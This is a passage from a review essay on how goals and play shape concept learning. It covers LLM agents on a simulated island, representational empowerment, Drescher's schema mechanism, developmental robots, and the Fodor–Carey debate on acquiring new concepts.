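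The model did not change during the 30 hours, so any learning had to be in the notes. The researchers tested this by deleting every mention of one idea from an agent's files and comparing the edited agent with the original over five runs of each task. One agent's typical result fell from six towers to two without its notes on making cubes from the rock, while its other three scores did not change significantly. Another agent had learned to throw cubes while jumping. Without those notes, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire, though it put more objects there in total, perhaps because it went back to carrying them up.

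Notes could also do harm. One agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. The agent that never climbed had written that jumping was useless for getting over obstacles, marked this as verified, and advised its future self not to waste time trying. Like the adults who avoided every black block after one penalty, this agent stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected its belief.

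These deletions are strong evidence that particular notes caused particular skills, at least in the three agents the researchers selected. The comparison with new agents is less informative about play. It shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but the study had no agents that spent the same time on assigned exercises or a methodical survey, and such agents might have learned more.

The jumping throw is the best argument for letting agents explore freely, because the researchers didn't know it was possible. A coding model had added the effect when it wrote the island's program. Six agents discovered it, and one tested it. A cube thrown straight up from the ground reached a height of about 20, but one thrown while the agent was rising in a jump reached 32. The agent suspected that the cube picked up the agent's upward speed, but the cube might also have gone higher just because it started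 higher. So the agent threw another cube on the way down, when the extra starting height would still help but the agent's downward speed should hold the cube back. It reached only 16. Like the preschoolers who stood the glued beads on end, the agent had found an action that could distinguish between two explanations.

The agents did not always reason this well. They also theorized that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island had no simulated air.

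### The persona and the training text

The agents had some encouragement from a file in the folder, which described each one as loving to explore and learn new things and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The file did not mention games or suggest any activity, but an agent playing a curious character might well do what these agents did.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents for 30 hours without this file and with much shorter instructions. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which makes it unlikely that the persona produced the variety. But the test used only five agents and counted types of activity from a fixed list, and the catalogue of play episodes does not include these runs. The agents also still had the note files, with instructions to record techniques, and the automatic message that kept them going,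 without which they might have stopped.

The persona was not sufficient either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the full persona but engaged in a much narrower range of activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents made pictures on the ground. The catalogue lists about 15 play episodes per run for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi. Differences between the models, or between the coding assistants that ran them, evidently mattered more than the description of a curious character.

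The agents more likely took their ideas from human writing. Bowling, basketball, clock faces and memorials are all familiar from text, and a model that knew nothing about them would be unlikely to invent so many in 30 hours. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) reports the same dependence in a much smaller model that was told to set its own tasks on a computer. It wrote a calculator, a password generator and a prime number checker, all common exercises in programming texts. It explored its surroundings only when its instructions encouraged it to, and it repeated tasks it had not written down.

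The model behind the island agents had never seen this island, so the agents had to discover there that the rock makes cubes and that a jump adds height to a throw. Cloos and colleagues use this to argue that the agents weren't merely replaying examples from training. The argument holds for what the agents learned about the island, but their habit of inventing challenges could still come from the training text. Children also take many of their games from other people, though they play long before they can read about it. To test whether the habit depends on such examples, researchers would need an equally capable model trained on text with no descriptions of games or hobbies, which would be very expensive to make.

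## How goals decide which concepts are kept

A learner that pursues many goals also has to decide what to keep from them. The agents on the simulated island, for example, kept some notes that held them back. A child has a similar problem with concepts, because she could draw far more distinctions than she could use. She could group the cups in a kitchen by colour, by number of scratches or by distance from the window, and each grouping would be accurate. Yet children learn to tell cups from bowls and mostly ignore the scratches. One explanation is that people form and keep the concepts that help them do things.

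### What objects are for

As *The nature of label-induced categories* points out, knives, wrenches, toothbrushes and pens have a similar shape and length, but people treat them as different kinds of thing because they have different uses. Infants start to take account of use at about 1 year. In Träuble and Pauen's 2007 study, *The role of functional information for infant categorization*, infants of 11 to 12 months grouped unfamiliar objects by a working part once they had seen what the part did, according to the review *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*.

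In *How to Investigate the Concept of Concepts* (2008), Pauen and Träuble explain the logic of this kind of experiment. Two groups of infants see the same objects and actions, but a small feature of the object produces an interesting effect for only one group. Both groups have had an equal chance to look at the feature, so if only one uses it to tell the objects apart, the effect must be the reason.

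Booth, Schuler and Zajicek (2010), in *Specifying the role of function in infant categorization*, tested whether any eye-catching event would do as well. They showed infants of about 16 months four clay objects of the same kind. One kind could hang from a hook and swing into chimes, and another could scoop up couscous. The experimenter then asked for "another one of these", and the infant chose between two new objects. Nobody had shown what the new objects did, so the infant had to choose by appearance. Each group had 16 infants, and guessing would give 50%:

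| What the four objects did | Infants chose the matching object |
|---|---|
| All did the same job | 68% |
| All made the same striking movement | 46% |
| Each did a different job | 53% |

Only the shared job helped infants group the objects. Infants watched about equally closely in all three groups, so the benefit didn't come from attention alone. In another experiment, infants saw one object at a time. After one object from the first set, 12 of 16 infants who had seen it do its job could pick out others of its kind, compared with 5 of 16 who had not. After a second object, the groups no longer differed significantly, which suggests that seeing a use mainly helps infants form a category sooner. *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization* reports no sign that infants formed categories when the actions had no visible or audible effect.

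Young children nevertheless tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape. *Beyond the Shape of Things* (Zuniga Montanez, Kita and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an object's use is too hard for them to grasp. The study randomly assigned 24 infants aged 17 months to two groups. One group learned names based on use in seven weekly sessions, for example that a "kiv" is anything that cuts Play-Doh, whatever its shape. The other group played with the same objects but heard no names and saw no demonstrations. Both groups then took a test with new names, objects and uses. The trained infants extended a name by use 58% of the time and the others 40%, where guessing would give 33%. Infants can evidently learn to name things by use, and probably rely on shape because they can see it at once. But the trained infants' vocabularies grew no faster, so naming by use was not clearly a better strategy.

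Older children name objects by their use with less help. Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000), in *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts by Their Functions*, taught 112 two-year-olds names for new objects. The children extended the names to other objects with the same use when they could make sense of how an object's appearance related to what it did, even when they had to discover the use themselves. In *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000), 4-year-olds were more likely to name objects by use when the use plausibly explained why the object was built as it was. They were also more likely to do so when they answered slowly.

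This is good evidence that children's categories depend partly on what objects can do. It is weaker evidence about the child's own goals, because in most of these experiments an adult chose and demonstrated the object's use.

### Categories made on the spot

Adults can create a category for a goal they have just acquired. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have few properties in common, and the dog is much more like other mammals than like the stereo. They belong together only because of the goal of losing as little as possible.

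Barsalou gave people lists of items and asked them to pick out the members of a goal-based category and rank how good an example each was. People agreed that some members were better examples than others, just as most people think a chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase. But these categories were much less well established in memory than ordinary ones such as fruit. Barsalou suggested that a goal-based category could become established if someone used it often. Most people never need a lasting concept of things to save from a fire, but a frequent traveller might develop one of things to pack.

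### Putting a value on a concept

A machine that forms concepts to serve its goals needs a way to decide which concepts to keep. Earlier concept-building programs often kept the ones that made their solutions shorter. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose keeping concepts that expand what the learner can later model and plan. They give the example of a child learning to cook, who doesn't need a chemical model of food. Knowing that bigger pieces take longer to cook will help her with many dinners, so it is more useful to her than most details of one past dinner.

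Their learner builds a model for its current task and keeps a library of concepts that it carries from one task to the next. It can edit both, for instance by adding a concept, removing one or making one more precise. Representational empowerment measures how much these edits can determine what the learner will be able to represent:

$$\max_{p(u)} I(U;Z')$$

Here U is a series of edits, and Z′ is the learner's model and library afterwards. This is the formula for empowerment over the outside world, with edits replacing actions and representations replacing external states. If four possible edits reliably lead to four different libraries, the learner has 2 bits of representational empowerment.

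Giving one concept four different names would also produce four different libraries. Dai and colleagues therefore count only differences that change which goals the learner can reach by planning with its model, so new names add 0 bits.

This restriction makes the measure different from information gain. Suppose a robot wants to get toys out of boxes. Each box is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and its base is equally likely to be stamped with a star or a moon. Checking the lock and checking the stamp each give the robot 1 bit of information, but only being able to represent the lock helps with its goals, because it can then plan to fetch a key.

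### A practical score

The robot can't list every concept it might invent or every goal it might one day have, so Dai and colleagues use a simpler score for a candidate concept σ:

$$V(\sigma) = q(\sigma)\sum_{g \in W(\sigma)}\big[p(g \mid M+\sigma) - p(g \mid M)\big] - \lambda c(\sigma)$$

W(σ) is a sample of goals that the robot can't yet reach but might reach with the concept. For each goal g, the robot tries plans with and without the concept in its model M, and p is the rate at which the plans succeed. The sum is the gain in achieved goals. The robot multiplies this gain by q(σ), an estimate of how likely the concept is to be valid, and subtracts c(σ), the penalty for keeping the concept, weighted by λ. It accepts the concept if the score is above zero and the successes are reliable.

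With invented numbers, and a weighted cost of 0.5 for each concept, the score might work like this:

| Candidate concept | Gain in achieved goals | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Three goals rise from 0 to 0.8, so 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| Stamped with a star | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Opened by the catch on the window side | One goal rises from 0 to 0.5, so 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.05 |

The robot would keep only the first concept. The third works half the time, but only for one box, so it isn't worth its cost. Dai and colleagues prove that if costs are given a small enough weight and the robot can measure its goals exactly, the best set of concepts is the lowest-cost set that lets it reach as many goals as possible.

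The score can miss concepts that are useful only together. A concept of keys does little for a robot without a concept of locks, or the reverse, so each might score badly alone. Dai and colleagues test groups of proposed concepts together before accepting them, but the individual scores can still be too low.

### Seventy adults and their flasks

The first of three experiments tested whether people choose representations in this way. The 70 participants were adults aged 18 to 40, so the results are not evidence about children. The closest related work with children is *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), which found that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are when they investigate causes. But that study is about control over the outside world, not the choice of concepts.

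Participants in Dai and colleagues' study played an alchemy game with flasks that varied in temperature, colour and weight. Changing one flask could affect others, and participants had to work out how. At each step, they chose how finely to observe (two, four or eight levels per property), then changed one property of one flask. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. After up to 20 steps, participants reported the causes they had found and tried to reach two goals, such as setting a flask's weight to a particular level.

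The middle level was detailed enough for the goals without adding too much noise. Over four tasks, participants' use of the middle level rose from 35% to 46% of choices, while their use of the coarsest level fell from 25% to 17%, which suggests they didn't just want the simplest view. They also took about the same time to choose at every level, so the middle level probably didn't take less effort.

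People who used the middle level more also reached more goals, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.24). Individuals did not reliably do better on tasks where they used it more, so the correlation may reflect differences between people. Some participants may also have chosen the middle level because people often pick the middle of three options.

In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted the choice of level better than the other rules, but it added little to a baseline that included habits such as repeating the previous level, which participants did 67% of the time. This baseline improved the fit by 928 units of log-likelihood over random guessing, and representational empowerment added about 12 more. When Dai and colleagues varied their assumptions about what participants had learned from each observation, the typical gain was close to zero. The experiment shows that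 people adjust how finely they observe, but it provides only weak evidence that they use this particular rule.

### The same game with simulated learners

Simulations can show whether the rule would help a learner that did use it. Dai and colleagues built agents that learned in the same way from the same tasks and differed only in how they made their two choices. They scored each agent on how accurately it recovered the causal links, with 1 as a perfect score. In the main set of tasks, the middle level was the least noisy:

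| How the agent chose the level | How it chose what to change | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Empowerment over the flasks | 0.70 |
| Information gain | Empowerment over the flasks | 0.43 |
| At random | Empowerment over the flasks | 0.38 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.60 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |

Choosing the right level mattered more than choosing what to change. All three levels scored about equally on information gain, so an agent that used it chose among them almost at random. An agent that always used the middle level scored 0.71, even though it changed things at random. Representational empowerment therefore helped by leading the agent to a good level, and an engineer who already knew the right level would not have needed it.

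When the finest level was the least noisy, the agents switched to it and chose it 97% of the time. When the coarsest level was the least noisy, they failed: they still chose the finest on 91% of steps and scored 0.14, while agents that always used the coarsest scored 0.52. Dai and colleagues explain that the rule favors outcomes the agent can bring about at will, and eight levels allow more of these than two. An agent that pursues this kind of control can still get the causes wrong.

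### A language model that invents concepts

In both of these experiments, the learner chose from a fixed set of concepts. In the third, a language model invented the concepts and wrote them in a formal planning language. Some were properties or relations, such as "locked" and "holding", and others were kinds of action, with their required conditions and effects. The language model also proposed practice goals. A second program carried out the plans in two simple grid-based games, BabyAI and a version of Zelda, and reported what worked.

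The system kept general actions, such as getting a key before going on. It discarded an action that only picked up an object at one particular position, because the action worked but helped with too few goals.

To test the score itself, Dai and colleagues ran a version without it that kept every concept that passed the reliability checks. They froze each library before testing it:

| Success rate | With the score | Without the score |
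|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, next level in training | 51% | 20% |
| BabyAI, earlier levels again | 61% | 24% |
| BabyAI, new levels | 47% | 3% |
| Zelda, next level in training | 24% | 7% |
| Zelda, earlier levels again | 51% | 12% |
| Zelda, new levels | 48% | 6% |

The differences are large, though they come from only three runs of each system. They show that keeping every concept that works can be a serious mistake. It is unclear whether this score is the best way to choose, because no version used a simpler rule, such as keeping the concepts it used most often.

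The system also did better on new levels than WorldCoder, in which a language model writes code that models the game and seldom deletes anything. In BabyAI, the system's library was less than half the size of WorldCoder's. But WorldCoder did better on the next level in Zelda, and Dai and colleagues regard the whole experiment as preliminary.

### When the goals change

Every system succeeded less than 15% of the time on one new BabyAI level, which required putting one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. The language model could propose a concept of two objects being next to each other, but none of its practice goals involved a relation between two objects. Because the concept didn't help with any of these goals, the system dropped it before reaching the level that required it.

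A learner with more varied goals would have had a reason to keep the concept. Dai and colleagues recommend more diverse practice goals, and children at play set themselves many odd ones. A child who crosses the room on a row of cushions has to pay attention to how close together they are. Nobody has tested whether play preserves concepts this way, but if it does, goals that seem pointless at the time would have a practical benefit.

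Past goals can also make a useful concept too narrow. Casler and Kelemen (2005) found that young children who had seen a tool used once treated it as meant for that job and avoided using it for another job it could have done. In Casler and Kelemen (2007), 24-month-olds were less strict: they went back to the same tool for the job they had seen, but also used it for a different one. *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees* describes a further narrowing between about 5 and 7, when children come to think of an object's function as its usual purpose rather than whatever its user wants to do with it. This helps a child pick the right tool quickly, but she may overlook a tool that could do an unusual job.

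Barsalou's categories suggest a way around both problems. Someone escaping a fire doesn't need to have stored a category of things to save, because she can put it together from concepts she already has. A machine could likewise safely discard "next to" if it could reinvent the concept when a goal required it. Dai and colleagues' system had no chance to do this, because the language model could not propose new concepts once the test began.

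## Machines that build their own concepts in stages

When a language model proposes concepts for a robot, it draws on what people have already written. A baby can't read, yet within a few years she can represent objects, places and causes well enough to plan with them. Since the 1980s, a few researchers have tried to build machines that learn such concepts from sensor readings and motor commands alone.

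A robot's camera produces thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "toy". The numbers a toy produces change with the viewing angle, and a toy hidden behind a screen produces none. If the designer doesn't include toys among the things the robot can represent, the robot has to find a pattern in the numbers that can serve as its concept of a toy. Guerin reports two arguments by the roboticist Rodney Brooks against having designers supply the concepts. A robot with its own kinds of sensors and motors may need different concepts from a person, and engineers can't observe their own thinking well enough to know which concepts they use.

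### Drescher's schema mechanism

Drescher (1980), in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.*, sketched a mechanism for building Piaget's schemas from one another, and he later described a working program in *Made-Up Minds* (1991). The program controlled a simulated baby with one hand and one eye in a world of 7 by 7 squares. Ramstad (1993) describes the details in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*. The baby had ten actions. It could move its hand or its gaze one square in any of four directions, and it could open or close its hand. About 140 sensor items, each on or off, indicated conditions such as whether something was touching the fingers. The program began with no information about which actions affected which items.

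Each schema has a context, an action and a result:

```
something touches fingers / close hand / hand holds something
```

The schema is a prediction of what would follow if the baby closed its hand, not an instruction to close it. The program records how often the prediction comes true.

The program can't test every possible schema. A context may require each of the 140 items to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁴⁰, or more than 10⁶⁶, possible contexts for every action. Drescher's method, marginal attribution, adds one item at a time:

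1. The program starts with ten bare schemas, each with an action but no context or result.
2. For each action, it compares how often each item turns on after that action and after other actions. If the difference is large enough, it creates a schema with that item as the result.
3. For each schema with a result, it compares how often the result follows when each other item is on beforehand and when it is off. If an item makes a large difference, the program creates a more specific schema with that item in the context.

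Suppose the baby acts at random 1,000 times and closes its hand on 100 of them. In 5 of those 100 cases, a toy happens to be touching its fingers, and the baby ends up holding it. Closing the hand leads to holding something only 5% of the time, so a program that looked for reliable results would discard the connection. But the baby never starts holding anything after the other 900 actions, so the learning program keeps the connection in step 2. In step 3, the program finds that the result followed all 5 times when something was touching the fingers and none of the other 95 times, which makes the more specific schema very reliable.

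Schemas can also form chains, in which the result of one is the context for the next. The program can treat all the chains that lead to the same result as a single new action, such as moving the hand to a certain spot from wherever the hand starts.

### The hidden toy

When the simulated baby looks away from a toy, the visual items for that toy turn off. The baby's sensors may then give the same readings whether the toy is still there or has moved, so no combination of current readings can represent the toy while it is out of view. The program needs a new item to represent it.

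It gets one from a schema that is often wrong. The toy moves round four positions and stays at each for about 200 steps on average. A schema which predicts that looking at one of these positions will reveal the toy succeeds only about a quarter of the time. But if the baby has just seen the toy there, the chance that it has not moved ten steps later is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^{10} \approx 95\%$$

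Success must therefore depend on something that lasts and that the sensors don't show. When a schema is unreliable overall but usually works again after it has worked once, the program creates a synthetic item for it. The item is on when the schema would succeed if the baby tried it now. For one position, the item might change like this:

| What happens | Visual items for the toy | Synthetic item |
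|---|---|---|
| The baby looks and sees the toy | On | On |
| It looks away | Off | On |
| It keeps looking elsewhere for longer than the toy usually stays | Off | Unknown |
| It looks back and the toy has gone | Off | Off |

In the second row, the program uses a synthetic item to represent a toy that it can't sense. It can also set the item from indirect evidence, such as a prediction from another reliable schema. *The Constructivist Learning Architecture* (Chaput, 2004) gives the example of a robot that can't see whether a door is locked. Its schema for opening the door sometimes fails, and the synthetic item comes to represent whether the door can be opened.

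The program can use a synthetic item in new schemas just like a sensor reading. In Drescher's main run, an item for something touchable at a certain spot came to predict that the baby would see an object if it looked there. An item for something visible came to predict that the baby's hand would touch something. Linking sight and touch this way is a large part of what a concept of an object does. But the program had a collection of items, each tied to a particular action and its result, which Guerin describes as only an approximation to the concept.

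Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) note that babies seem sensitive to hidden objects at 3.5 months but don't retrieve them until about 8 months. One explanation is that they remember the object but can't yet use one action to make another possible. To test this, the researchers taught 7-month-olds the necessary actions and then had them retrieve toys that were either visible or hidden. The actions were equally difficult in both cases, but the infants made more attempts guided by the toy when they could see it. The researchers suggest that memory for a hidden object strengthens gradually, so it can affect looking before it can guide a reach. Drescher's items can't represent such a weak memory because they can only be on, off or unknown.

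### What it learned and why it stopped growing

Drescher's program learned to grasp objects, move its hand and its gaze to any position, touch what it saw and look at what it touched. Each of his two main accounts reported a single long run, so the results might have depended on a lucky sequence of events or an undocumented detail of his code.

Ramstad rebuilt the program from the published descriptions and ran it 20 times with different random actions. Eighty schemas could describe how an object shifts in view when the gaze moves. Drescher's run found 55 of them, and Ramstad's runs found between 30 and 51, although his program could hold only about half as many schemas. This is good evidence that marginal attribution works. But Ramstad did not get the chained actions running, which the links between sight and touch depended on. His program created synthetic items, but he excluded schemas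 that used them from his analysis. The most interesting result, about hidden objects, therefore still depends on Drescher's own work.

Only 2 of the 20 runs reached their planned 10,000 steps. The others ran out of space for schemas or for combinations of items. Drescher had used a parallel computer with more than 4,000 processors, and he too had run out of memory. Chaput identifies four causes:

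- The program builds complex schemas one item at a time and keeps all the intermediate versions.
- It has to compare each new synthetic item with every schema, both as a possible context and as a possible result. With 7,400 schemas, roughly the limit in Drescher's later run, one new item adds 14,800 comparisons.
- Each new chained action starts its own family of schemas.
- The program never deletes anything.

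A faster computer would postpone the problem, but the number of schemas could still grow exponentially. Chaput's design gave each level a fixed amount of space, for which candidate schemas competed. The system learned one level until that level was fairly stable, then froze it and used its patterns as input for the next. According to Guerin, this reproduced everything Drescher's mechanism did, and Chaput also used it to control a robot that collected objects.

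That robot could tell only which of five sectors of its view an object was in. If it turned until an object moved into the middle sector and then drove forward, the object often drifted to one side, because it had not been exactly in the centre. The robot formed a synthetic item for this situation and learned to make a second turn before setting off. It could now make a finer distinction than its sensors could at any single moment. But once a level was frozen, the robot could not correct the schemas on it.

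### From raw sensors to places and objects

Drescher's baby had to work out what its items meant, but each item already signalled something useful, such as contact with the fingers. Benjamin Kuipers and his colleagues at the University of Texas built in less. Their robot started with no information about what kinds of sensors it had or how they were arranged. Kuipers accepted that babies might inherit such knowledge, but argued that it would then have been learned through evolution, so researchers would still need to explain how it could be learned.

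Pierce and Kuipers (1997) gave their robot a series of learning methods. As Guerin describes them, they worked like this:

1. Sensors. The robot groups sensors whose readings are similar. Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, for example, so the robot can use similarity to estimate how they are laid out.
2. Motors. It tries out motor commands and learns what kind of motion each produces, from how the pattern across its sensors changes.
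3. Behaviours. It learns to move while holding some feature constant. If the feature is distance from a wall, the robot follows the wall.
4. Places. Following a wall eventually ends, perhaps at a corner. The robot stores the view there as a place and learns which behaviour leads from one place to another.

The last step turns a continuous stream of readings into a small set of places with routes between them. A corner became a unit in the robot's ontology because one behaviour stopped there and another could begin, not because the designers had told the robot what a corner was. Two corners may look the same, so Kuipers and Beeson (2002) had the robot use its map of routes to tell them apart.

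Modayil and Kuipers (2004) extended the approach to objects. Their robot first mapped its surroundings as if nothing moved. When its sensors detected something in a space that had been empty, it grouped those readings and tracked them as a possible object. It learned the shapes of objects and, by trying random movements, found actions that reliably changed one property, such as an object's position. This way, it could learn that it was able to push a bin but not a chair.

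In a later simulation by Mugan and Kuipers (2008), a robot arm learned which distances mattered as it learned to push a block. It began with continuous measurements and divided them at values that improved its predictions. The point where the hand meets the block is a natural place for such a division, because the block moves only once the hand reaches it.

These robots relied less on ready-made categories than Drescher's baby did, but their designers still chose the statistical methods and the order in which the robots applied them. The arm also received the positions of the hand and block as numbers, so it did not have to find either in an image.

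### Repeating the same stage

In *Bringing up robot*, Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005) proposed a stack of levels that would all learn in the same way, to avoid designing a different method for each stage. At the bottom, built-in reflexes make the robot wander and avoid obstacles. Each level above has an abstraction part that groups similar inputs and an anticipation part that learns which group tends to follow which. A sequence that keeps recurring becomes a single input for the next level up.

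For example, the first level might group sonar readings into "wall on the left" and "wall ahead". The second might treat following a wall to a corner as one unit, and the third might learn a route through several corners. Once a level accurately predicts the one below, it takes control, and exploration begins at the next level.

Motivation was supposed to drive the whole process by steering the robot away from situations that were too easy or too hard to predict, but Blank and colleagues had not yet worked out this part or built the full design. Their first experiments tested other parts that a self-motivated robot would need, using tasks the researchers chose. In the first, a teacher showed a simulated robot how to follow walls. The researchers also had to deal with forgetting, because a robot crossing a large open space receives the same input again and again, and a neural network trained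 on that input can lose what it learned elsewhere. They added a filter that saved examples only when the situation changed.

### What counts as a new stage

Guerin looked through these programs and others for the kind of change that Piaget described, and concluded that none convincingly showed it. His example is a baby who uses a stick to get a toy. A younger infant who has seen this done hits the toy with the stick but doesn't adjust her aim. An older infant notices that some blows bring the toy slightly closer and changes how she hits it. Guerin finds two features in this change:

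- The infant modifies an old skill and produces new skills from it, instead of only using it as a step in a longer sequence.
- What she has already learned lets her notice something in the world that she could not have noticed before.

Chaput's robot had the second feature, since it could find relations among its schemas only after forming them. The robot dog on the play mat used looking to help it bite, but it moved on because its progress had slowed and didn't rework its old skills. Many other systems had just two levels, one for basic skills and one for combining them.

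The programs' worlds may have been part of the problem. Chaput's robot encountered only identical balls on a flat floor, which left little more to discover. A useful concept of a container covers things that are half inside, too big to fit, squeezed in or leaking out. One program that Guerin reviews had a ready-made container schema with a fixed list of slots, including contents and surface, and could not represent most of these cases. He also found almost no methods for analogy, which a learner needs to recognise that a new effect resembles one it already knows. Guerin wrote in 2011, and neural networks have since made it routine to learn useful features from raw images, so the first step is much easier now.

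### Concepts that old concepts cannot define

Sloman argued that children need to gain concepts they can't define in terms of their old ones, which he called substantive ontology extension. This is more radical than combining existing concepts. A learner who can represent red things and round things can define a category of red, round things, which is convenient, but she could already describe every member of it.

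When a wire cube turns in front of a lamp, the lines of its flat shadow grow, shrink and cross in complicated ways. A learner who can represent only flat lines has to learn many separate patterns, while one who can represent a rigid cube in three dimensions can explain them all with a single rotation. But the cube can't be defined in terms of flat lines, because many different solid objects could cast the same shadow.

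Sloman thought that such concepts get most of their meaning from the theory they belong to. He used the term "symbol tethering" for the way a few links to observation help tie that theory to this world rather than another possible one. Biologists used the concept of a gene in this way long before anyone could identify a gene chemically. Drescher's synthetic items partly fit this account. They can't be defined in terms of current sensor readings, but each is still tied to one schema and its success. The concept of a cube, by contrast, explains many observations at once, including some that nobody has made yet.

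A new ontology can also let a child work out what must happen. Sloman called such discoveries toddler theorems. Suppose a child pulls a slack string and the toy on the end doesn't move at first. She could learn from many trials that slack strings usually behave like this. Or she could understand that the string has to straighten before it can pull anything, and apply this to a string or rope she has never used. Sloman suspected that human geometry began with such abilities, and he doubted that learning from statistics could produce them, because frequencies show only what usually happens.

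His evidence came mostly from informal observation. It is hard to tell from watching a toddler whether she understands that something must happen or has only learned to expect it, so toddler theorems are still a conjecture about children as well as a challenge for machines.

### How much to build in

Sloman developed the engineering side of this idea with Jackie Chappell, a biologist at Birmingham who studies animal cognition. *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005) starts from the contrast between precocial animals such as chickens, which are capable from the start, and altricial ones such as crows and humans, which begin helpless but often develop more flexible skills. Gopnik later drew on the same contrast. Sloman and Chappell applied it to individual abilities, since a single animal can have both kinds. A human baby, for example, can suck almost at once but takes years to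 learn to tie a knot.

A 2007 paper used the term "preconfigured" for abilities that genes specify fairly directly. Genes might also supply mechanisms that use early experience to build further abilities, which the paper called "meta-configured". Some of these mechanisms might begin to work only after earlier learning had given them material. A child could then inherit a general ability to learn language without inheriting any particular language. For a robot designer, this means that some built-in parts should build new learning mechanisms, and that some should start working only later.

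Chappell had helped study Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent straight wire into hooks to lift food out of a tube. This looked like a good example of flexible ability. But biologists later saw wild crows of the same species bending twigs to make tools, so Betty may have relied more on inherited behaviour than people first thought. This possibility makes it harder to sort abilities into the two kinds, though it fits the idea that inheritance and experience combine.

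Sloman and Chappell described what such a design would need, but they did not build a machine that extended its ontology in this way or discovered toddler theorems. Drescher's much simpler mechanism is therefore better tested, at least for the kinds of concept it can form.

### Can anyone learn a truly new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that this kind of growth is impossible. He reasoned that a person learns a concept by forming a hypothesis about which things fall under it and testing the hypothesis against examples. To learn that "gleeb" means red or square, she has to consider the hypothesis that gleebs are red or square, which she can do only if she can already represent red, square and "or". She can combine old concepts, but she can't learn to represent anything she couldn't represent before. Fodor concluded that the basic stock of concepts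 must be innate.

The argument applies directly to the theory theory, because Bayes' rule can shift confidence among hypotheses but can't supply one that is missing.

Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children can acquire a word first and its meaning later. *Building Minds* (2026) summarises her main example, how children learn to count. Infants can represent rough quantities and keep track of up to three individual objects, but neither ability gives them the concept of exactly seven. At about 2, a child can recite "one, two, three, four, five" much like a nursery rhyme. She then learns what "one" means, and later "two" and "three". Even then, if someone asks her for five toys, she may just grab a handful.

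Between the ages of about 3 and 4, a child realises that the last word in a count tells her how many things there are. Carey proposes that the child notices that moving one word along the list matches adding one object. Until then, the number words were placeholders, with an order but almost no numerical meaning. The parallel gives meaning to all of them together. Carey calls this Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

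Critics say that this explanation tacitly assumes the missing concept. To see the parallel, the child has to represent "one more", which already contains much of the idea of number. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) add that her evidence would also fit a system in which the numbers start again after the last word she knows, so something must lead her to the ordinary numbers instead. Beck (2017), as *Building Minds* reports, replies that this could be a constraint on how she processes the words, such as a learning bias or the structure of language. A constraint can guide her to a concept that she does not already represent.

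The insight may also be less sudden than Carey suggests. Kathryn Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) found that many children who could count out a requested number of objects still did not know that when one object is added to a set, the next word in the counting sequence gives the new total.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) built a computer model that searched for rules to explain how people use number words. It first learned "one", then "two" and "three", and then jumped to a general rule for counting, much as children seem to. But the researchers had given it operations for comparing sets, moving along a list and repeating a procedure. The counting rule was a combination of these, so the result is consistent with Fodor's view.

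Fodor is right in a formal sense about any machine with a fixed program, since the program limits what the machine can ever represent, but we can infer little from this limit about what a learner can do in practice. A programming language can express a chess program as soon as it is installed, but nobody can play chess on the computer until someone writes that program. Similarly, a child who has worked out how to count can solve problems that she had no realistic chance of solving before. For machine design, it is more useful to ask which concepts a learner can reach in a reasonable time, and Carey's theory at least suggests how a memorised list could help.

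### Redescribing what a learner can already do

Children can also gain concepts by reworking knowledge they already use. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called this representational redescription and set out the theory in *Beyond Modularity* (1992). A child first masters a task with knowledge she can use only by carrying out the whole procedure. She then recodes that knowledge in a form other parts of her mind can use, and later in a form she can put into words. Success can start this process, whereas Piaget emphasised failure and conflict as drivers of development.

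Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of about 4 balanced them fairly well by moving each block until it felt right. Children of about 6 placed every block at its middle, failed with the weighted ones, and sometimes said these could not be balanced. By about 8, children could balance both kinds. The 6-year-olds did worse because they had turned part of what they knew into a theory that things balance in the middle, and were ignoring what they could feel. But a child with an explicit theory can apply it elsewhere and discover where it is wrong.

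Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. Younger children mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left something out, while older ones added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. She took this to mean that the younger children could carry out their drawing procedure but could not yet insert something new into it. However, Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997) found that young children could draw a man with two heads, so some of the difficulty may have been in thinking of an idea.

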